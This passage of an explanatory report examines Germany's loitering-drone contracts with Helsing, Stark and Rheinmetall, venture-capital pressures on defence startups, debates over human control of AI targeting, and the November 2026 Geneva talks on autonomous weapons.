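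With the code, Germany could in principle hire another company to continue the work if Helsing raised its prices, failed or changed owners. This protects Germany better than any rule about shareholders' nationality. But the handover covers only the common base, not the software in the HX-2 and Virtus attack drones, and modules that plug into the base can still be closed. Germany would also need the training data for functions that rely on machine learning, and engineers who understand the code.

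Germany has secured more limited terms for the attack drones. Both contracts include "innovation clauses" that oblige the companies to keep delivering upgraded versions, according to Page (2026), in *Germany awards Stark and Helsing contracts to deliver next-generation strike drones*. The clauses should keep the drones current, but they do not give Germany the right to write the updates itself, so it still depends on the two companies.

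Public evidence is scarcest for parts. The German sensor maker Hensoldt will supply three missile warning systems for Helsing's CA-1 Europa combat jet, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Infrared missile warning systems from Hensoldt to equip Helsing autonomous combat aircraft*. Stark has bought AeroMass Technologies, a specialist in supply chains for defence manufacturers. Neither fact establishes where the processors, motors and batteries in the HX-2 and Virtus come from. Their origin matters because American export rules can apply to a foreign weapon that contains American components, and production of a drone assembled in Bavaria would stop if an imported motor ran out.

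### Germany's first strike drones

Germany's purchase of loitering munitions shows how much a government has committed to the new companies. The Bundeswehr bought test drones from Helsing and Stark in April 2025, according to Calibre Defence's *Bundeswehr's 45th Panzer Brigade to get loitering munitions*. In February 2026 the defence ministry asked parliament to approve initial purchases of €269 million from each company, with options that could raise Helsing's total to €1.46 billion and Stark's to €2.86 billion.

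These were framework contracts, which set terms and a ceiling for future orders. The state must pay for the first order if the drones qualify. It has no binding obligation to buy more, as osna.fm's *German Bundestag Approves €150 Million to Procure Loitering “Kamikaze” Drones* notes. The ceiling can help a company raise money or plan a factory, but it is not revenue.

| Supplier and drone | First order | Ceiling the ministry sought or planned | First order as share of ceiling |
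|---|---|---|---|
| Helsing, HX-2 | €269m | €1.46bn | 18% |
| Stark, Virtus | €269m | €2.86bn | 9% |
| Rheinmetall, FV-014 | €300m | €2.4bn | 13% |

The budget committee approved the first orders for Helsing and Stark on 25 February, with the votes of the governing parties, but capped each company's contract at €1 billion. Purchases above that need fresh approval (Table.Media, *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits*, 2026). The seven-year agreements also require the ministry to report to parliament on future spending (DroneXL, 2026). The caps cut the possible total for the two companies from €4.3 billion to €2 billion, and Stark's maximum fell much more than Helsing's.

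One reason for the caps was that parliament did not want to commit to one design for years. New defences or tactics may make an advanced drone obsolete within months, as the left-wing daily junge Welt explains. Röwekamp had also said that questions about price, quantity and technical capability remained open. Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* attributes the caps partly to the dispute over Thiel. It puts Stark's first order at about 2,200 Virtus drones. That works out at about €122,000 each, roughly twice the price of an HX-2, though the Virtus is larger.

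The caps also left money for a competitor. The committee approved the purchase of Rheinmetall's FV-014 on 15 April, and the Bundeswehr signed the contract a week later (Fiorenza, 2026, *Bundeswehr orders FV-014 loitering munition from Rheinmetall*). Rheinmetall says it makes the drone entirely in the EU and will begin deliveries in the first half of 2027. The ministry had planned to spend up to €2.4 billion on it, according to Table.Media's *The federal government plans to purchase Rheinmetall combat drones* (2026), although Andreas Schwarz had told C4ISRNET that Rheinmetall would get the same spending plan as the startups (*Once reluctant, Germany goes big on one-way attack drones*, 2026).

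With three suppliers, Germany can shift its orders if one drone performs poorly. The first orders come to €838 million, less than a tenth of the whole multi-year programme, which Andreas Schwarz has put at roughly €9 billion.

### Officials and public money

The companies have close ties to the governments they sell to. Helsing's co-founder Gundbert Scherf was previously on the management team of the German defence ministry, according to POELLATH, a law firm that advised one of the company's investors. Helsing's board includes Denis Mercier, a former head of the French air force, and Quantum Systems' founder came from the Bundeswehr. People with these backgrounds know what soldiers need and how a ministry buys. They may also get meetings that a rival would not, and officials who hope for a job in the industry have a reason to be generous to it. These careers are not evidence that anyone improperly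 influenced the drone contracts.

The practice has gone further in the United States. *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* (Elke Schwarz, 2025) reports that more than 50 former Pentagon officials work for venture capital firms and typically press the Pentagon to spend more on new technology. Schwarz is a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London and a leading critic of venture capital in defence.

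European public lenders have changed their rules too. In 2024 the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, dropped its requirement that projects with both civilian and military uses earn more than half their revenue from civilian customers. In 2025 it opened its lending to purely military projects, though still not to weapons and ammunition. The same year the EU created SAFE, a €150 billion loan scheme for arms purchases. Under SAFE, parts from outside the EU and a few partner countries may make up no more than 35% of a product's component costs. For larger drones and military AI, the maker must also be free to change the design without a foreign government's permission. These tests of supply and design control are a better guide to a weapon's independence than who owns its maker.

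The European Commission has since proposed AGILE, a programme for fast defence innovation. The German parliament's defence committee had it on its agenda in July 2026 (Bundestag 2026). Germany has also passed a law to speed up military procurement. In 2025 the defence ministry sent parliament's budget committee a record number of proposals for contracts above €25 million, more than 100, according to the ministry's review (BMVg). That is about two a week, and the committee can hardly examine each one as closely as it did the drone contracts.

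On 4 October 2026, during a visit to Kyiv, Chancellor Friedrich Merz announced that Germany would pay for tens of thousands of Quantum Systems interceptor drones for Ukraine. The drones are part of a winter aid package worth more than €1.3 billion, according to Militarnyi's *Germany to Fund Tens of Thousands of Quantum Systems Interceptor Drones* (2026). A joint venture between Quantum and the Ukrainian company WIY Drones developed the interceptors, and workers in Ukraine will build them. Quantum's co-chief executive, Sven Kruck, argues in *Quantum Systems* that the expansion will also build industrial capacity for Germany and its allies.

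The arrangement gives Ukraine production on its own soil and a German company a large customer, paid for by German taxpayers. Ukraine needs the drones urgently because Russia is using more jet-powered attack drones, which older defences struggle to catch. The announcement did not specify models, so outsiders cannot yet judge the price.

### Fragmentation, valuations and hype

Critics worry that each European government will pay for its own champion. Armies would then buy small numbers of incompatible systems at high prices, a long-standing weakness of Europe's arms industry. Germany's combat cloud, for example, replaces part of a shared project with a national one. Helsing's short-lived factory in Plymouth, part of a planned £350 million British investment, is another warning, because it closed once the Royal Navy chose a competitor. Supporters can reply that the shared fighter programme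 failed after years of argument, and that software with open interfaces can connect systems from different countries. Each state would still be paying to develop much the same thing.

Valuations are also much higher than firm orders. Helsing's $18 billion valuation is nearly 60 times its first German order for the HX-2, and about 16 times the most it can sell under that contract without another vote in parliament. Stark's valuation is at least 13 times its first order. These gaps show how much the companies need governments to keep buying. They do not prove that Helsing is overvalued, because it has other products and customers, and investors are paying for profits many years away.

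Elke Schwarz argues that venture capital makes this pressure worse. A venture fund usually has to return its investors' money within about ten years. Most startups fail or do modestly, and around 6% of deals produce 60% of the returns, so the few successes may have to grow 50-fold or even 100-fold to make up for the rest. A startup must also show progress every 12 to 18 months to raise its next round, while the Pentagon has often taken 18 to 24 months to complete a contract. The startup therefore has reason to overpromise, and its investors have reason to push the government to buy faster. In 2016, for instance, Palantir sued the US Army over a tender that shut it out, won, and later secured an $823 million contract. The Pentagon now more often uses flexible agreements that are faster than normal procurement but receive less oversight.

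Elke Schwarz (2026) argues in *Tech, Venture Capital and the Hype of War* that investors' ideas change how armies think about war. She points to Britain's aim of making its army "10x more lethal", a phrase borrowed from startup investing, and to Ukraine's Brave1 scheme, under which a unit earns 40 points for destroying a tank and about a dozen for killing a soldier. She fears that companies and investors who depend on war for their returns will help make war seem normal, and she thinks Europe is quickly following American practice.

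Her account of the incentives is convincing, and Stark's missed targets and Helsing's early troubles in Ukraine show why buyers should discount startups' promises. The effect on armies is harder to establish, because most of her evidence is American and the Russian invasion gave European governments their own reasons to buy faster. Ukraine would probably have sped up its purchasing even without venture funds.

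The German drone purchase only partly fits her argument. The ministry ordered thousands of drones before the drones had finished qualification, and junge Welt reports that the Bundeswehr wants to test and develop them further with the troops and the manufacturers. This resembles the startup habit of releasing a product early and fixing it in use. But parliament more than halved the spending the ministry had sought and made the first orders conditional on qualification.

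Supporters answer that private investors bear the development risk, and they did pay for much of the early work on the HX-2 and Virtus. That is an advantage over the traditional system, but the public still bears some of the risk. The German state is paying for the combat cloud's development, and public funds such as the NATO Innovation Fund own shares in some of the startups. Once a brigade has trained with a company's drones and relies on its updates, the government may also have to rescue the company if it runs out of money.

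## Can military AI be kept under human control? The companies and their critics

If European states control their weapons' software, they can set their own rules for its use. Supporters see this as an ethical argument as well as a strategic one. Helsing says it seeks technological leadership so that democratic societies can "control their ethical standards".

Supporters of military AI believe that Russia and other authoritarian states will build AI weapons whatever Europe does. If Europe abstained, they argue, it would be less able to deter those states, and the least scrupulous of them would decide how armies use the technology. Supporters also trust democracies more with these weapons, because voters, courts and journalists can hold a government to account for what its army does. They add that an accurate weapon endangers fewer bystanders than an artillery barrage, and that a person still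 makes the decision to kill.

Russia opposes binding rules, so the first point is hard to dispute, but it justifies less than supporters often suggest. Europe may need drones that resist jamming, but that doesn't mean it needs drones that choose their own targets. An arms maker in Moscow could also make the same argument about Europe.

Accuracy protects civilians only if the weapon is aimed at the right target. According to Fiorenza's *Ukraine conflict*, Helsing's HX-2 carries a 4 kg payload, so a hit on a truck should do less damage to the house next door than a heavy bomb would. But the smaller payload would not protect the people inside a school bus that the software had mistaken for a truck. Cheap drones may also lead armies to attack targets they would otherwise have left alone.

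Accountability does not reliably prevent harm either. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing from an international coalition of campaign groups, cites reports that link military AI to serious harm to civilians in American operations in Iran and Israeli operations in Gaza. The United States and Israel both have elected governments. Courts and a free press make a later investigation more likely, which is valuable but does not protect the people already harmed.

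### Who counts as a democracy

Helsing pledges to sell only to democracies. It says it chooses them using "quantitative and qualitative guidelines" and an internal process that must be transparent and standardised. Its ethics page does not include the guidelines or name any country that failed them, so outsiders cannot check how strict they are.

According to Contrary Research, a site that profiles companies for investors, Helsing at first used the Economist's Democracy Index. The index did not settle borderline cases or measure the moral standards a country follows in war. Helsing now holds ethics workshops for all its staff, but the co-founders make the final decision.

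Ukraine is a borderline case. For years the index has classed it as a "hybrid regime" rather than a democracy, so a strict cut-off would have kept Helsing out of the war in which it made its name. Judgement is probably better than a score here, but the founders profit from the sales they approve, which is a good reason to want someone else involved. German companies already need a government licence to export weapons, which is a firmer safeguard than a voluntary pledge that future owners could drop.

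A country can also stop being a democracy after it has bought the drones. Helsing could then refuse further deliveries and updates, but the drones would still fly. Helsing would have even less influence over a buyer that held the source code, as Germany does for the core of its combat cloud. The company's pledge therefore conflicts with its argument for sovereignty, because the more freely a customer can change and use its weapons, the less Helsing can do if that customer turns authoritarian.

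### What the critics object to

Much of the criticism that names the European companies is about money. Artists called for a boycott of Spotify in November 2021, when Daniel Ek's investment firm, Prima Materia, led Helsing's first funding round, and again in 2025 after it led another. They objected that revenue from streaming their music was supporting military technology. Ek invested through Prima Materia, not Spotify, so the connection is indirect. By July 2024 Prima Materia was Helsing's largest shareholder, with about 17%.

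Helsing raised $1.8 billion in 2026 despite the boycotts. Keeping a human in the loop would not satisfy artists who don't want their work to fund weapons at all. The dispute over Peter Thiel's stake in Stark is also about who profits and who gains influence. Elke Schwarz's criticism of Brave1 is more directly about how weapons are used, because she objects to a scheme that awards points for killing.

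Groups that campaign against autonomous weapons mostly write about the technology in general. Stop Killer Robots' briefing cites Ukraine as an example of where armies now deploy such weapons, but does not mention Helsing, Stark, Quantum Systems or Brave1. Its objections apply to a European drone only if it does what the campaigners describe.

Campaigners' central objection is that a machine cannot weigh a human life. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, spare anyone who is surrendering, and call off a strike if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Software can estimate how closely a shape resembles a tank, but campaigners want a person to decide whether destroying the tank is worth the risk to a family sheltering beside it. More accurate software would not fully meet this objection. Stop Killer Robots worries that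 diplomats' heavy focus on legal compliance may lead them to neglect the broader case for human control. It wants a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

Campaigners also argue that autonomy makes responsibility unclear. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that some governments agree, because the laws of war place duties on states and individuals, not on machines, while Russia and the United States reply that existing law is enough. Existing law holds a state responsible for what its army does, whatever the weapon, but punishing an individual is harder. If a commander launches a drone in good faith and it hits a bus, it is possible that neither the commander nor the engineer who trained the software has committed a crime.

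Cheap autonomous technology could also spread quickly. A guidance module in Ukraine already costs as little as $50, and armed groups could copy software that recognises vehicles. Pope Leo XIV and many humanitarian groups want rules before AI weapons become too common to regulate easily, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### Three ways to attack a tank

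Suppose a pilot locks a drone onto a tank on screen, the radio link fails, and the drone finishes the attack alone. At the HX-2's top speed, a drone covers a kilometre in about 14 seconds. Because a person selected the tank, the drone is not an autonomous weapon by the definition in Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), and companies and campaigners have little to argue about. The pilot can no longer stop the attack, but a gunner cannot stop a shell after firing it either.

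Better software could lengthen that interval. UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status* describes Helsing co-founder Niklas Köhler's idea that a drone could break off its attack if a tank crew hid behind smoke, then attack again once the smoke cleared. By then the crew might be surrendering or an ambulance might have arrived, and the pilot's approval would be based on an outdated view of the scene.

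It is harder to say who is in control when the drone finds the target and a person approves it, which is roughly how Helsing's HX-2 works. The drone receives a report with coordinates and a description, such as a tank in a fixed position. After the operator orders the launch, it flies to the area, looks for the target, and attacks once the operator confirms that it has found the right one. UAS Vision reports that Helsing calls this an operator "on the loop", which usually means that a person supervises and can step in. *Helsing's HX 2 simulator at Enforce Tac* (Barone, 2026) reports that the company's representatives spoke of human-in-the-loop control at a trade fair in early 2026. "In the loop" fits better if the drone cannot attack without the operator's confirmation.

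The companies say a person stays in charge because an operator has to confirm the software's proposals. Campaigners ask for meaningful human control, which requires the person to understand the situation and be able to refuse. An operator with only seconds to decide may approve whatever the software proposes.

Helsing concedes much of this. It writes that how well a person checks AI depends strongly on mental workload, fatigue, interface design and how reliable the AI seems. If operators relax as the software gets better, some of the improvement is lost. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software proposes a wrong target twice in 100 attacks and an alert operator catches half of these errors, so one wrong strike goes ahead. A better version makes one error in 100, but the operator has come to trust it and catches only one error in ten. That leaves 0.9 wrong strikes per 100 attacks,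 so halving the software's errors has reduced wrong strikes by only a tenth.

The companies also want each operator to handle more drones. When Helsing announced the HX-2, it promised swarms "controlled by single human operators" (reproduced in Defence Leaders, *Helsing Unveils Swarm Capable Strike Drone*). *DSEI 2025* (Rozouvan, 2025) reports that Helsing's partnership with the Danish company Systematic aims for "less operators and more drones". If ten drones found their targets in the same minute, one operator would have six seconds to judge each. Armies could test whether human approval is still a real check by slipping wrong targets into simulator training and counting how many the operators reject.

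A drone that searches an area and attacks anything matching a category, such as "tank", is an autonomous weapon by any common definition, but campaigners would not necessarily ban it. In a statement published by Human Rights Watch (2019), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons". Human Rights Watch has since proposed banning systems that inherently lack meaningful human control and those that target people, and regulating the rest. Such a treaty might allow a drone that targets only tanks, for a short time and far from any civilians, but it would ban one that targets soldiers.

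The HX-2 may be technically close to this. Rozouvan writes in *Helsing to mass-produce AI-enabled HX-2 UAV in UK* that Helsing advertises it as immune to electronic warfare, which would mean it could still search for, identify and engage targets after losing contact with its operator. In July 2025 Helsing's head of sales, Simon Brünjes, said the drone had automatic target recognition but that Ukraine would not use the feature, to avoid hitting civilian targets such as kindergartens. If he is right, the customer chose this limit, and an army under enough pressure could drop it.

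Jamming adds to that pressure. An operator can confirm a target only while the drone's video feed is working. Locking on early gets round a short-range jammer, but if the enemy jams a much wider area, the link fails before the target comes into view. The drone can then turn back, strike the reported coordinates even though the target may have moved, or search for a target by itself. Turning back keeps a person in charge but wastes the mission. An army that loses many attacks this way will be tempted to let its drones search by themselves. Fibre-optic cables and better radio links reduce the temptation, but a promise to keep a human in the loop is harder to keep when jamming is strong.

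### The Geneva conference of November 2026

International rules could take some of that choice away from individual armies. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which they can add protocols on particular weapons. They last added one in 2003. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

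How many countries support new rules depends on what they are asked. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 that have at some point supported a legally binding instrument. Halfway through the November conference, its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number at 98. By September, 76 states had said they were ready to move to negotiations. The largest number, 163, voted in a UN General Assembly committee on 29 October for negotiations on "an instrument". Only the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, according to Løvold (2026), *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. That wording did not commit anyone to a binding treaty, which may explain why so many agreed.

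The conference began with a text setting out elements of a possible instrument, which an expert group had finished on 5 September after three years of drafting. Russia, the United States and other states had already weakened it. According to Human Rights Watch, their objections led to the removal of references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons. The final version also omitted earlier references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, qualities that would help show whether an operator approving a target understands what the drone is doing. It kept a description of autonomous weapons and the principle that complying with international law requires human judgement and control.

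Russia then sought to confine observers, above all the EU, to a slot at the end of the day, and complained that the EU was using its speaking time to "politicise the discussion", according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026). The EU had often used that time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. When the conference opened on 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda, and delegates had to continue informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

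*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the last night. Løvold writes for a newsletter from Lex International, which advocates stronger international law. A clear majority at first backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. During Friday night its supporters gave up the word "protocol", then accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the draft still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three.

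The final decision, announced on Saturday 21 November, was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with a report due in 2028. The rules could be binding or optional. Negotiators told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that this was better than nothing. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, calling it "a significant step forward". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, called it "an empty agreement". The states committed themselves to working on a text, which is more than Russia seemed ready to accept at the start of the week. But Russia and the United States can each still veto whatever the talks produce.

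### Where the European governments stood

Germany and France took a middle position in Geneva. Stanciuc reports that Germany, home to Helsing, Quantum Systems and Stark, supported an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol, while France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts. Moyes (2025) reports in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* that both had joined a statement by 42 states in September 2025 that the draft elements were ready for negotiation. These positions may be consistent, since a state can want negotiations without wanting every rule to be binding.

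Britain did not join that statement, although it had called the CCW the best place to make progress. Moyes, who writes for the British campaign group Article 36, accuses Britain of praising the CCW mainly to keep the subject out of other forums. In November, two EU diplomats named Britain among the countries that resisted binding rules, along with the United States, Israel, Turkey, Japan and South Korea. British voters may disagree with their government. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute, 94% of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons, though pollsters in such surveys rarely ask people what they would give up for a treaty.

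Ukraine, Poland and the Baltic states were not among the 42 states that signed either, though Finland and Norway, which also border Russia, were. Not signing doesn't prove that a state opposes a treaty, but Ukraine would have more to lose than most from a rule that limited its drones while Russia's stayed unrestricted.

### A treaty without Russia

Supporters of military AI see the outcome in Geneva as confirmation that Europe's adversaries will not accept limits. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* describes the dilemma of governments that want to restrict military AI responsibly without adopting limits that "a less conscientious enemy" could exploit.

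Campaigners conclude that states should stop waiting for consensus. Stop Killer Robots points to Article 8 of the CCW, under which any state party can propose a new protocol. If a majority of the parties, at least 65, agree, they hold a negotiating conference open to all countries. By September, 70 parties had said they wanted negotiations, but some of them may refuse to bypass Russia and the United States, especially after so many softened their demands in November. The alternative is to negotiate outside the CCW, as states did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The head of the Norwegian Red Cross has urged Norway and others to prepare such a process.

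Swissinfo notes that several countries have withdrawn from the mine treaty. They include Finland, Poland and the Baltic states, which accepted the ban in safer times but gave it up because they feared a Russian attack. They might abandon a ban on autonomous weapons for the same reason.

How much military capability Europe would lose under a treaty without Russia would depend on the terms. Rules like those Human Rights Watch proposes would still allow terminal guidance, and would let the HX-2 keep attacking vehicles if its operators had enough time and information to refuse an attack. Europe would be at the greatest disadvantage under heavy jamming, when a Russian drone might keep searching while a European one would have to turn back. Stop Killer Robots accepts that some states will stay out, but argues that those which still value international law should go ahead without them.
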